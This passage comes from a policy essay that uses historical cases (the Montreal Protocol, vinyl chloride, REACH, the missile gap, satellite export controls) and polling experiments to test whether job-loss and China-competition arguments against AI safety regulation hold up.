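The remaining uses were harder to give up. Industry valued the American refrigerators, air conditioners and other equipment that depended on CFCs at about $135 billion, and had no ready replacement for the gases. Other countries had also done much less than the United States. The European Community agreed to cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by only 30%, and it overtook the United States as the largest producer. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to limit the other uses, DuPont and its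 customers formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. They complained that if the United States acted alone again, foreign producers would take the business and the ozone layer would benefit very little.

This was a good argument because CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere, so a kilogram released in France does as much damage in Texas as a kilogram released in Delaware. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, the EPA let its proposal lapse.

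### How a treaty turned the complaint around

Binding foreign producers too would address the companies' complaint, and by 1986 the companies had a reason to want this. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs, and a settlement gave the agency a deadline for deciding. Members of Congress were threatening to limit the chemicals whether or not other countries did. The companies now faced either a treaty that bound their competitors or an American rule that did not. In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would support an international limit on the growth of production, and DuPont said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

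Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Four of its terms dealt with the problem of rivals:

- Industrial countries had to halve their production and use of the main CFCs, measured against 1986, by the end of the 1990s.
- The treaty would take force only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had joined.
- Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of that date, and later had to stop importing products that contained them.
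- Developing countries with low consumption could delay the cuts for ten years.

The two-thirds condition protected the countries that joined early, since none of them had to cut production until countries making up most of the market had joined. The trade penalties then discouraged countries from staying out. A foreign producer had gained from the American aerosol ban by doing nothing, but under the treaty a producer in a non-member country would lose its customers in every member country, and each new member would shrink its remaining market. An American company also could not escape the limits by moving its plant to a non-member country, because it could not sell the chemicals back to its old customers.

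A reciprocal rule lowers qL in the break-even calculation, because rivals bear similar costs, and raises H, because they also stop causing harm. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits over more than a century, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Making the same cuts alone would have cost as much but brought about $1.4 trillion in benefits. These figures rely on very long forecasts, but they would have to overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by a factor of more than 60 for the costs of unilateral cuts to exceed the benefits, before counting any loss to foreign competitors. The industry was right that a treaty would be much better, but it had not shown that acting alone would be a mistake.

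China and India stayed out despite the penalties until members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Every UN member state eventually joined. Governments could monitor compliance fairly easily because a small number of large chemical plants made nearly all the CFCs. By contrast, monitoring is one of the main difficulties with proposed AI agreements with China.

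### Substitutes, profits or the ozone hole?

Historians disagree about how much the treaty owed to new technology. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that, well before 1987, progress on alternatives to CFCs made it easier for governments to act. This fits the aerosol ban, since manufacturers already had other ways to make a spray can work. It fits refrigeration less well. According to the campaigners' case study, DuPont suspended its research on alternatives once Reagan took office and regulation looked unlikely. When the treaty was signed, the compounds that could replace CFCs in refrigerators were known, but nobody produced them on a large scale. Companies had no reason to do so until governments restricted CFCs, which were cheaper.

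DuPont also stood to profit. *There's money in the air* (1997) describes the coalition behind the treaty as one of "the green and the greedy", in which environmentalists joined with a company that expected to profit from the rules. The Rapid Transition Alliance says DuPont hoped to sell its CFC alternatives in Europe. A large company with a research budget could replace CFCs more easily than its smaller competitors.

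That motive probably helped turn DuPont from an opponent into a supporter, but it did not make the company eager. In early March 1988, six months after the treaty, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. If profit had been the main reason, the company would not have needed to wait for the panel.

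The Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists reported in 1985, frightened the public and made the danger easier to picture. Some accounts credit it for the 1987 Montreal Protocol, but negotiators agreed to halve CFC production while the hole's cause was still in dispute, just before the measurements that tied it to chlorine came out. The hole had more influence on the 1990 decision to end CFC production altogether.

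The 1987 treaty left out several other chemicals that destroy ozone, and it did nothing about the CFCs already inside refrigerators and foam. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to limit HFCs until 2016, when they added them to the same treaty and again restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

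## Do the predicted losses of jobs and leadership come true?

Researchers can compare what a safety rule cost with what people predicted before it took effect. One of the best-documented cases is vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that workers at its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. The legal limit on vinyl chloride in American workplaces was then 500 parts per million (ppm) of air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut it to 50 ppm in April as an emergency measure. It then proposed a limit of no detectable amount, which in practice meant less than 1 ppm.

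Companies replied that they could not meet such a limit. The Cry Wolf Project, a campaign website critical of industry, quotes a chemical trade association's warning in March that any limit below 50 ppm would mean "liquidation of a major industry". It also quotes a witness for Hooker Chemical, who predicted in July that at least 50,000 jobs would be lost.

The largest forecast came from Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm hired by the plastics industry. It warned that the country could lose 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65–90 billion of production a year. According to *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, a trade magazine article from August 1974, the firm assumed that every PVC resin plant in the United States would shut at once and that customers would find hardly any substitutes within a year. It therefore estimated how much the economy depended on PVC, but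 did not assess whether the rule would close the plants.

OSHA's final rule, issued in October 1974, was slightly looser than the proposal. It set an average exposure limit of 1 ppm over an eight-hour shift and allowed brief peaks of up to 5 ppm. The industry sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in January 1975 and rejected the claim that it was technologically infeasible, according to ELR's case summary, *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975). The summary also mentions the recent deaths of 13 vinyl chloride workers from liver cancer.

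The plants complied within about 18 months. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress, estimates that they spent $228–278 million. OSHA's own technical consultant had forecast about $1 billion, roughly four times as much. Companies' costs rose and they lost some production capacity, but the study found little evidence of financial strain.

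Engineers had foreseen most of what the companies did, such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation and automating production, but not a process for stripping vinyl chloride out of the resin. That process came into commercial use within a year of the rule. It reduced workers' exposure and improved PVC production.

### Twenty-eight rules

Campaigners remember the worst predictions, so a single case is weak evidence about forecasts in general. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. For the other 11, they were roughly right or impossible to judge.

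These were government forecasts. In a draft of the study, Harrington and colleagues (1999) explain that they left out industry estimates because companies have a reason to exaggerate. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within its stated range or, if the forecast gave a single figure, within 25% of it.

The evidence is less favorable to regulation than total costs suggest. When Harrington and colleagues examined the cost per unit of pollution removed, they found that OSHA and EPA forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were often lower than forecast because a rule had achieved less than officials expected. Steel companies, for example, spent far less than forecast on OSHA's 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many of them did not fully comply. In such cases both C, the cost of compliance in the break-even calculation, and H, the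 harm averted, are smaller than predicted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a later set of reviews in which regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 of 22 rules by at least a quarter.

Cost forecasts were most consistently too high for rules that let companies choose how to cut pollution, for example by trading permits. Before companies in the United States began trading sulphur dioxide permits in the 1990s, some industry estimates put the cost as high as $1,500 a ton. By early 1999 a permit cost about $150. Power companies had found that they could blend more low-sulphur coal into their fuel than engineers had thought. Railway deregulation, which was unrelated to the rule, had also made that coal cheaper to transport.

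Two more OSHA rules from the 1970s show that innovation does not always make a rule easier to meet. OSHA expected its limit on cotton dust to cost textile companies about $280 million a year, but they spent about $83 million. Foreign competitors were already forcing them to replace old machines, and the new ones were both faster and cleaner. So competition from abroad, which opponents usually cite as a reason not to regulate, made this rule cheaper to obey. OSHA made the opposite mistake with lead, counting on new smelting technology that never spread. The only American smelter of its kind to adopt a promising process went bankrupt. By 1994 most of the plants that the Office of Technology Assessment examined still had not met the old limit, let alone the new one, and protected workers mainly with respirators.

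Researchers can only measure the cost of rules that governments adopted. If officials tend to drop the proposals that would do the most economic damage, the adopted rules will cost less than the average proposal. The encryption industry's forecast of lost sales went untested because the government changed the rules first. Most of these comparisons also ignore indirect costs, such as investment that companies decide not to make. In economic models from 1990, the full long-run cost of regulation was 30–50% higher than what companies spent on compliance.

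### Jobs lost and jobs moved

A rule that raises a factory's costs can increase or reduce the number of people it employs. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (1998), in *Jobs versus the Environment*, separate three effects:

- Cost effect: the factory needs more of everything, including workers, to make the same amount of product.
- Factor shift: pollution control may need more or less labour per dollar than ordinary production does.
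- Demand effect: higher prices reduce sales, so the factory needs fewer workers.

Suppose a factory spends $100 million a year, 20% of it on 400 workers who cost $50,000 each. If a rule adds $1 million to its costs and labour's share stays at 20%, the factory needs 404 workers for the same output. But if it raises prices by 1% and sales fall by 1.5%, it needs only about 398. If sales fall by just 0.5%, it needs about 402. In this invented example, the result depends on how easily customers can switch to other suppliers. A factory with strong foreign competitors is more likely to lose jobs.

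Morgenstern and colleagues studied data from 1979 to 1991 on American paper, plastics, oil and steel plants. On average, each extra $1 million of environmental spending was associated with a gain of 1.5 jobs. The margin of error runs from a loss of about three jobs to a gain of about six, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative.

Officials often used this average to predict the effects of new rules. In *Environmental Regulation and Industry Employment*, Belova, Gray and colleagues (2013) applied a similar method to ten industries and more years. Like the original study, theirs found no large job losses, but some of the gains were implausibly large. Companies would have had to spend nearly all their pollution-control money on hiring to produce such gains, although pollution control in these industries consists largely of equipment. The team, which included Morgenstern, could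 not explain the results and questioned the use of the earlier average. Both studies followed only plants that stayed open, though a preliminary check by Belova and colleagues suggested that regulation had little effect on closures.

Studies that compare places find much larger losses. Under the Clean Air Act, polluting factories face stricter rules in counties whose air does not meet federal standards. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Greenstone calculated that between 1972 and 1987 these counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to counties with cleaner air. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and labor markets* puts that loss at about 3.4% of manufacturing employment.

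Greenstone's figure of 590,000 lost jobs compares strict counties with lenient ones, so it counts a job twice if it moves from one to the other. If a strict county loses ten jobs and a lenient county gains the same ten, the gap between them grows by 20 although the country has lost none. The national loss could therefore be anywhere from zero, if 295,000 jobs moved this way, to 590,000, if none did. The comparison between counties cannot show where in that range the true loss falls.

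A job that moves from Ohio to Tennessee does not strengthen a foreign rival, so it does not support the argument from economic growth that regulation makes the country lose its industry. But Ohio's representatives in Congress, who vote on the rule, still have good reason to care about the loss.

A recent reassessment confirms the size of the loss but dates it differently. Greenstone had used air pollution readings to identify the counties under strict rules before 1978. Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, used the government's official lists and found that strictly regulated counties lost about 500,000 jobs relative to others, but only between 1978 and 1988. Before 1978 the government had classified whole regions together, and they found no clear effect on jobs or on soot and dust in the air. In 1978 the government began to classify each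 county separately and imposed tougher requirements on new factories. The air in strictly regulated counties then improved faster, and their polluting industries shrank.

In *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (2013), the economist Reed Walker followed individual workers after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Workers in newly regulated plants lost a combined $5.4 billion or more in earnings, mostly because they spent time without a job or earned less in the next one. According to IZA's *Award-winning paper on the costs of environmental policy* (2016), their average earnings fell by more than 5% over the first three years and began to recover only after about five. The total loss per worker equaled 20% of their earnings before the change.

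That last figure means a loss of roughly a fifth of one year's pay, because earnings fell by about 5% a year and the drop began to fade after five years. The European Commission's *Summarising Studies on the Impacts of Clean Transition Policies on Employment* (2025), a draft review by outside researchers, mistakenly describes it as 20% of lifetime earnings. The actual loss is painful but far smaller. Walker considers the total loss small compared with the law's estimated benefits. But the workers who lost their jobs were only a small fraction of the people who breathed the cleaner air, and the government could have compensated them.

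Evidence from other countries is much the same. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezlepretre and Sato, 2017) reviews research on trade, jobs, productivity and factory locations. They found short-run harm, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but it was small compared with general trends in production. Regulation also encouraged cleaner technology, but they concluded that the benefits did not cover the regulated companies' costs, which is evidence against the claim that strict rules usually pay for themselves.

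The 2025 European review also finds that job effects are generally modest and that particular industries and regions bear most of the losses. In Sweden, CERE's *Do industrial environmental concerns kill or create jobs?* found that environmental spending between 2002 and 2021 had no significant effect on employment in most kinds of manufacturing but clearly reduced it in pulp and paper. IZA World of Labor cites a study that found a more serious loss in Jiangsu, China, where a stricter wastewater standard cut employment at textile and dyeing firms by 7%.

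Nearly all of this research concerns pollution from established industries. It gives good reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment, but it is less informative about a new technology, where a year's delay might decide which company or country dominates the market.

### The German forecast against REACH

In 2001 the European Commission proposed that companies supply safety data on the chemicals they made or imported, including thousands that had been on sale for decades without thorough testing. The plan became a law called REACH. In 2002 the main German industry federation published a forecast of its effects by Arthur D. Little, the firm that had predicted the losses from closing the PVC industry. The firm described three scenarios, named Clouds, Storm and Hurricane. In the mildest, Germany would lose about 150,000 jobs. In the worst, it would lose 2.35 million jobs, about 6% of its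 total, and 6.4% of its economic output.

Economists who examined the study objected that it gave companies too few ways to adapt. If testing made a chemical unprofitable, much of the production that relied on it disappeared from the model. In practice, a manufacturer could often use another chemical or pay more for the same one. The Commission estimated that REACH would cost companies roughly €3–5 billion over more than a decade.

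The industry's warnings still had influence. In September 2003 the leaders of Germany, France and Britain wrote jointly to the Commission, warning that the plan could damage European competitiveness. The Commission's formal proposal the next month exempted polymers from registration and asked for less information on many other substances. The final version, which took effect in 2007, further reduced the data that companies had to supply on chemicals they made in small amounts.

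Germany had about 39.5 million people in work in 2006 and about 45 million in 2019, after the last main registration deadline. The chemical industry also employed slightly more people in 2019 than in 2007. These figures rule out anything like the 2.35 million lost jobs forecast in the Hurricane scenario, but a growing economy could easily have hidden a loss of 150,000. The Commission was too optimistic about costs, since companies had already spent about as much on registration by 2018 as it had expected for the whole period. Its error was still far smaller than the Hurricane scenario's.

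### The missile gap

Forecasts about rivals are harder to check than forecasts about costs, because the rival hides much of the evidence. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies had to guess how quickly the Soviets could build long-range nuclear missiles. In 1958 they estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 by the early 1960s, far more than the United States planned to have. Senator John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused President Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap".

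In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence agencies reported that it had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Even that estimate was probably too high, and the missile gap was in the United States' favor.

The original estimate mostly described what Soviet factories could produce if the government gave missiles the highest priority, but politicians repeated it as a prediction of what the factories would produce. The Air Force, which stood to receive money for missiles and bombers, argued for some of the highest numbers. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Photographs from secret spy planes made Eisenhower doubt the missile gap, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights.

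American intelligence has also underestimated rivals. In 1949 it thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949. Warnings about a rival are therefore not always exaggerated. In both cases the analysts had little direct evidence, and today's estimates of China's progress in AI have some of the same weakness. Such forecasts are more useful if they separate what a rival could do from what it is likely to do, and specify what evidence would prove the forecast wrong.

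### Satellite makers after 1999

Companies' warnings about export controls on satellites were more accurate. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped to investigate, and members of Congress feared that their advice had also improved China's missiles. In October 1998 Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to move commercial satellites back onto the list of military goods. From March 1999 manufacturers needed State Department licences to sell satellites or their parts abroad, even to NATO allies.

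American companies earned about 60% of the world's satellite-manufacturing revenue in the late 1990s, but their share fell to about 40% in the following decade. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, advertised a satellite without American parts subject to export controls, which China could launch on its own cheap rockets. In a 2007 government survey, American space companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the controls.

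The rules do not explain the whole decline. The telecommunications boom collapsed soon after 1999, and so few companies order large satellites each year that a handful of contracts can shift market shares sharply. The survey relied on companies' own judgement of why they had lost sales. But foreign customers complained about licensing delays, and a competitor designed a product specifically to avoid the American rules, which is stronger evidence of the rules' effect than the fall in market share alone.

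The satellite business moved mainly to Europe, so the United States did not lose as much ground to China as its lost sales might imply. China kept improving its own satellites, and in 2007 it built and launched one for Nigeria. Congress gave the president power to relax the controls in 2013, and the next year most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's more lenient system, though exports to China remained banned. This change suggests that a narrower rule in 1999 could have restricted China while doing less harm to sales to allies.

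### Why the forecasts err

Opponents of a rule have a reason to overstate its cost. In 1980 the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecasts of spending on pollution equipment with what companies later reported spending. The EPA usually overestimated, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Supporters of government projects have the opposite incentive, so they often understate costs and exaggerate benefits. Backers of the American supersonic airliner, for example, overstated the jobs it would create.

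A regulator can also overestimate a rule's costs without wanting to stop the rule. OSHA has to show in court that companies can comply, so it usually bases its forecast on equipment that already exists. It gets much of its data from the companies it plans to regulate. Harrington and colleagues add that overestimates are less likely to be corrected, because a company will complain about an estimate that is too low but has no reason to mention one that is too high.

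Many forecasters assume that only the rule will change. Arthur D. Little's figures for PVC and REACH were so large mainly because it assumed that factories, customers and suppliers would hardly change their behaviour. In practice, companies look for cheaper methods once they have to comply, as manufacturers of car air conditioners did after governments limited CFCs. But this takes time, and if governments had imposed the same limits at once, the early forecasts might have been much closer to the truth. When opponents delay a rule by predicting high costs, the delay can therefore help to make those predictions wrong, because companies have more time to adapt.

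Forecasts can also miss because officials change a rule before adopting it. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of twelve regulations in which agencies made cost-saving changes to every one before adoption. Forecasters often did not update their figures, particularly when the changes came in the last few days. A warning may then look wrong only because the government acted on it, so it is fairer to judge the forecast against the draft the forecaster had read. The final vinyl chloride limit was so close to the proposed one that this explanation hardly applies. REACH changed much more between 2001 and 2006, but not nearly enough to explain why the forecast of two million lost jobs was wrong.

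## Do these arguments change what voters and legislators think?

A forecast of lost jobs can persuade people even if it later proves wrong. Researchers use *framing experiments* to test whether such forecasts do persuade people. They randomly divide people into groups, give each group a different message, and ask everyone the same question. If the groups are large enough, a difference between their average answers shows how the messages affected their opinions. An ordinary poll shows how many people hold an opinion, but not which argument led them to it.

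Many framing experiments give people a single message, although in politics people usually hear a reply as well. In a 2013 study, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman concluded that the effect of a later reply depends on timing, repetition and how firm an opinion people formed after the first message. People with weak opinions tend to follow whatever they heard most recently, whereas people with strong opinions resist the reply. A company that wants to answer a safety campaign with an argument about jobs should therefore do so before people make up their minds.

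### Jobs and security in energy disputes

Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen tested competing messages about solar and wind power in a 2010 election survey. They asked about a thousand Americans whether they wanted new federal policies to promote renewable energy. Urpelainen describes the results for The Society Pages. Some people first read that renewable energy would create jobs or make the country energy independent. Both arguments raised support, among conservatives as well as liberals. But the gain disappeared if people also read that the policies would raise energy prices or threaten domestic coal production.

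Both sides in this experiment used arguments about the economy and energy supply. The warnings about prices and coal are closest to the growth argument against regulation, because they are about the economic cost of a proposed policy. They cancelled out the effect of the arguments for the policy, which is often enough for opponents of a new rule.

Bayer and Ovodenko (2019), in *Many Voices in the Room*, ran a more detailed test on fracking, the practice of injecting water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil and gas. In April 2016 they gave 1,668 Americans a neutral description of fracking. Most people also read an argument for it, an argument against it, or one of each. The jobs argument cited a consulting firm's estimate that fracking had supported more than two million well-paid jobs. The energy-security argument said that the United States had overtaken Saudi Arabia and Russia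 as the world's largest producer of oil and gas. People then rated their support from 1 to 6:

| Argument against fracking | No argument in favour | Jobs | Energy security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.32 | 3.78 | 3.75 |
| Water contamination | 2.42 | 3.07 | 2.60 |
| Earthquakes and other uncertain effects | 2.68 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| Less investment in renewable energy | 2.77 | 3.16 | 2.88 |

On their own, the jobs argument raised average support by 14% and the energy-security argument raised it by 13%, while the warning about water lowered it by 27%. When people read an argument from each side, support usually fell slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

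The two exceptions both involved energy security. Among people who read a warning about contaminated water, adding the jobs argument restored 0.65 of the 0.90 points lost, while adding the energy-security argument restored only 0.18. In a survey three months earlier, 46% of respondents had named energy security as the best argument for fracking and only 10% had named jobs. The more familiar argument was therefore weaker against the warning, perhaps because people had already taken it into account.

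Each version of the message reached only 122 to 151 people, so these comparisons are rough. When Bayer and Ovodenko corrected for the number of tests they had run, the gains from the jobs and energy-security arguments were no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The security message was also mild, praising American production without warning that a restriction on fracking would help Saudi Arabia or Russia.

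People's existing worries affected their response to the messages more than their knowledge did. Those who said they knew a lot about fracking responded much as others did, but people who had already named water contamination as the main risk reacted more strongly to the warning about it. There was tentative evidence that these people were also harder to persuade with the energy-security argument.

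An argument can also convince people of a fact without changing what they want the government to do. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016) gave 1,591 Americans fictional news articles about cutting greenhouse gas emissions. People who read an article about economic opportunity rated the effect of such cuts on the economy 1.16 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who had not read it. An article about national security raised the rating for security by one point. Most of each increase remained when the article also contained a passage denying human-caused climate change.

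The economic article slightly raised readers' general support for cutting emissions, but the security article had no clear effect on it. The denial passage lowered support, mostly among conservatives. The results imply a drop of about 0.6 points for an extremely conservative reader, 0.3 for a moderate and none for an extreme liberal. So denying the harm changed people's overall position more than talking about prosperity or security did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sample was more liberal than the country and many participants already supported emissions cuts, which left less room to raise support than to lower it.

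### An early experiment on the AI race

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one of the first experiments on AI competition with China, in a survey of 2,000 Americans. They published it in 2019, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the details. All respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group also read a short article, with a quotation from a national security official, arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. A second group read Elon Musk's warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third read a similar warning with an appeal from the physicist Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people.

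All participants rated how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should cooperate with China, including on common safety standards, even if it meant giving up some American advantages.

The article about staying ahead had little effect on either answer. Only Musk's warning clearly changed opinions, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. That result needs some caution, since the article quoting Hawking also warned of war and did not have the same effect. The argument for staying ahead may have looked weak because everyone in the experiment, including people who read no article, had already heard much of the security argument when they learned that China was spending billions of dollars on AI weapons.

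On average, people agreed weakly with both policies, and most did not treat them as opposites. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. The question also concerned military spending, so the experiment does not show whether talk of an arms race makes people oppose safety rules.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

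The largest experiment on politicians is Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff's *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of about 7,300 American state legislators. Each office received one of six messages, along with an invitation to a webinar. Three of the messages concerned economic and technological competition, and three concerned social and ethical effects. In each set, one message told a story, one gave expert information and one only introduced the think tank. According to their summary, one story described growing competition between the United States and China, and the other described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom police had misidentified with facial recognition software.

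The researchers measured how often legislators' offices clicked on the links, signed up for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the basic introduction, the stories raised engagement by 34% and the expert information by 28%. Engagement did not differ detectably between economic messages and social and ethical ones, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

This is useful evidence against the belief that politicians only pay attention to AI when somebody mentions growth or China. But clicks don't show how legislators would vote. A legislator may open a story about China to argue with it, or a staff member may have clicked instead. State legislators also have little responsibility for defence, so members of Congress might respond differently. The ethical story was also about an injustice that had already happened to a named man, which is easier to grasp than the possible loss of control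 over a future system.

Adam Zelizer's method comes closer to real decisions. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, where he met about 75 legislators in person. He had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each legislator. He could then check whether the briefings changed legislators' positions on those bills. If half the briefings on an AI bill mentioned competition with China, the same design would test the security counterframe far better than any email.

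### Choosing between safety and innovation

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between two imaginary proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal would strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, come from either governments or technology companies, and apply either nationally or internationally. Participants compared three pairs of proposals for AI at work, three for policing and three for warfare.

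People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. These figures understate the preference, because the two proposals in a pair had the same objective about 43% of the time, and then the objective could not affect the choice. If safety won a share s of the remaining pairs, then

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × s = 0.56,

which makes s about 0.6. When people had to choose between a safety proposal and an innovation proposal, they therefore picked safety about six times in ten. That is a clear preference but hardly an overwhelming one, though participants who weren't paying attention probably pulled it towards an even split.

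The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China it was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The preference was about the same for work, policing and warfare, even though participants had just read that AI could bring economic growth at work and an advantage on the battlefield. People who considered AI risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, while being on the political left or right made no difference.

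People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Most legislators, senior officials and executives belong to this group. If they judge the public by the people around them, they may overestimate how much voters want to put innovation first.

All of the proposals were to regulate, so people could choose innovation without rejecting rules. Choosing safety didn't mean accepting a Chinese lead either, because none of the proposals mentioned a rival state. The experiment is a fair test of whether people value safety above technological progress, which is close to the growth argument, but it provides little evidence about the security argument.

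### Safety or the lead over China?

American pollsters have asked about the trade-off more directly. Gallup did so in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition. Balara (2025) reported a similar question in a Fox News poll that December. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In September, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarised a poll for Politico.

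| Poll | What people had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Safety and data security rules against faster development | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| Balara | A careful approach against moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% fast |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards against no regulation, with opponents' argument attached | 78% for standards, 8% for no regulation |
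| Swartz | Stricter rules against possibly losing the lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard | Slowing down to reduce the risk against possibly falling behind | Split |

The size of the majority seems to depend on what people have to give up. Gallup asked about slower development without naming a rival. Fox News asked about a "careful approach", which sounds sensible, and mentioned no downside. In the AI Policy Institute's question, the alternative to standards was no regulation at all, which few politicians openly defend. An earlier poll reported by TIME asked voters about limits on AI that would serve both safety and national security, so they didn't have to choose between the two.

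The Politico poll is the strongest evidence that the security argument persuades the public. In it, 63% of people said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that danger. Some people who believed in the danger must therefore have been unwilling to risk losing the lead. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping it.

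A survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, while 19% preferred to allow it. The group's pollsters concluded that the prospect of China taking the lead "can soften support for restrictions", although rapid development remained a minority position.

The contrast between Politico and Change Research may come from the wording of their questions. Change Research asked about stricter *rules*, which a country might adopt without losing much time. Politico asked about *slowing down*, which makes losing the lead much easier to imagine. But the two firms also questioned different people in different months, so comparing their results cannot replace an experiment. To measure the effect of the argument, a pollster would have to ask a random half of a sample about a safety rule, and ask the other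 half the same question after telling them that the rule might help China.

Growth arguments against regulating AI are harder to make because many people expect the technology itself to destroy jobs. Supporters of nuclear plants and the supersonic airliner could promise work to engineers and construction crews. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workers. About as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Most also gave high importance to economic growth, about half to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. A truck driver from Minnesota told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, so a warning that limits on AI would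 eliminate jobs might not persuade him to oppose them.

### How people can want both

Most Americans think it is important for the US to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a March and April 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher, and 37% gave it a 10. Just as many, 72%, rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public broadly shared the White House's view of AI as a race.

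But the same people also wanted oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% gave it a 10. Since 72% gave high ratings to American leadership, at least 50% must have rated both highly. RAND's finding that people want to win the race is therefore no reason to think they want to win it without rules.

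This is consistent, because in the break-even calculation someone can value the lead very highly and still support a rule if they think that q, the added chance of losing the lead, is small or even negative. None of the poll questions above gives a figure for q, so each respondent has to guess it. Two people who care equally about staying ahead of China may give opposite answers because one expects a safety test to delay a product by a week and the other expects it to take a year.

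Others do see a conflict and put safety first. In March 2025 Change Research found that majorities supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress. In the same survey, a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. Swartz concludes that voters want both the lead and safety, but that most choose safety when they can't have both. He does not give the percentages, so it is hard to say how large those majorities were.

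A rule that also binds China would let people have more of both, and some respondents seem to lean that way. When Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked another option, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People who were more worried about China leaned towards the American government or private firms. They were no more likely than others to say that AI needed no oversight, though too few people chose that answer for this to be certain.

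### Persuasion is a poor explanation

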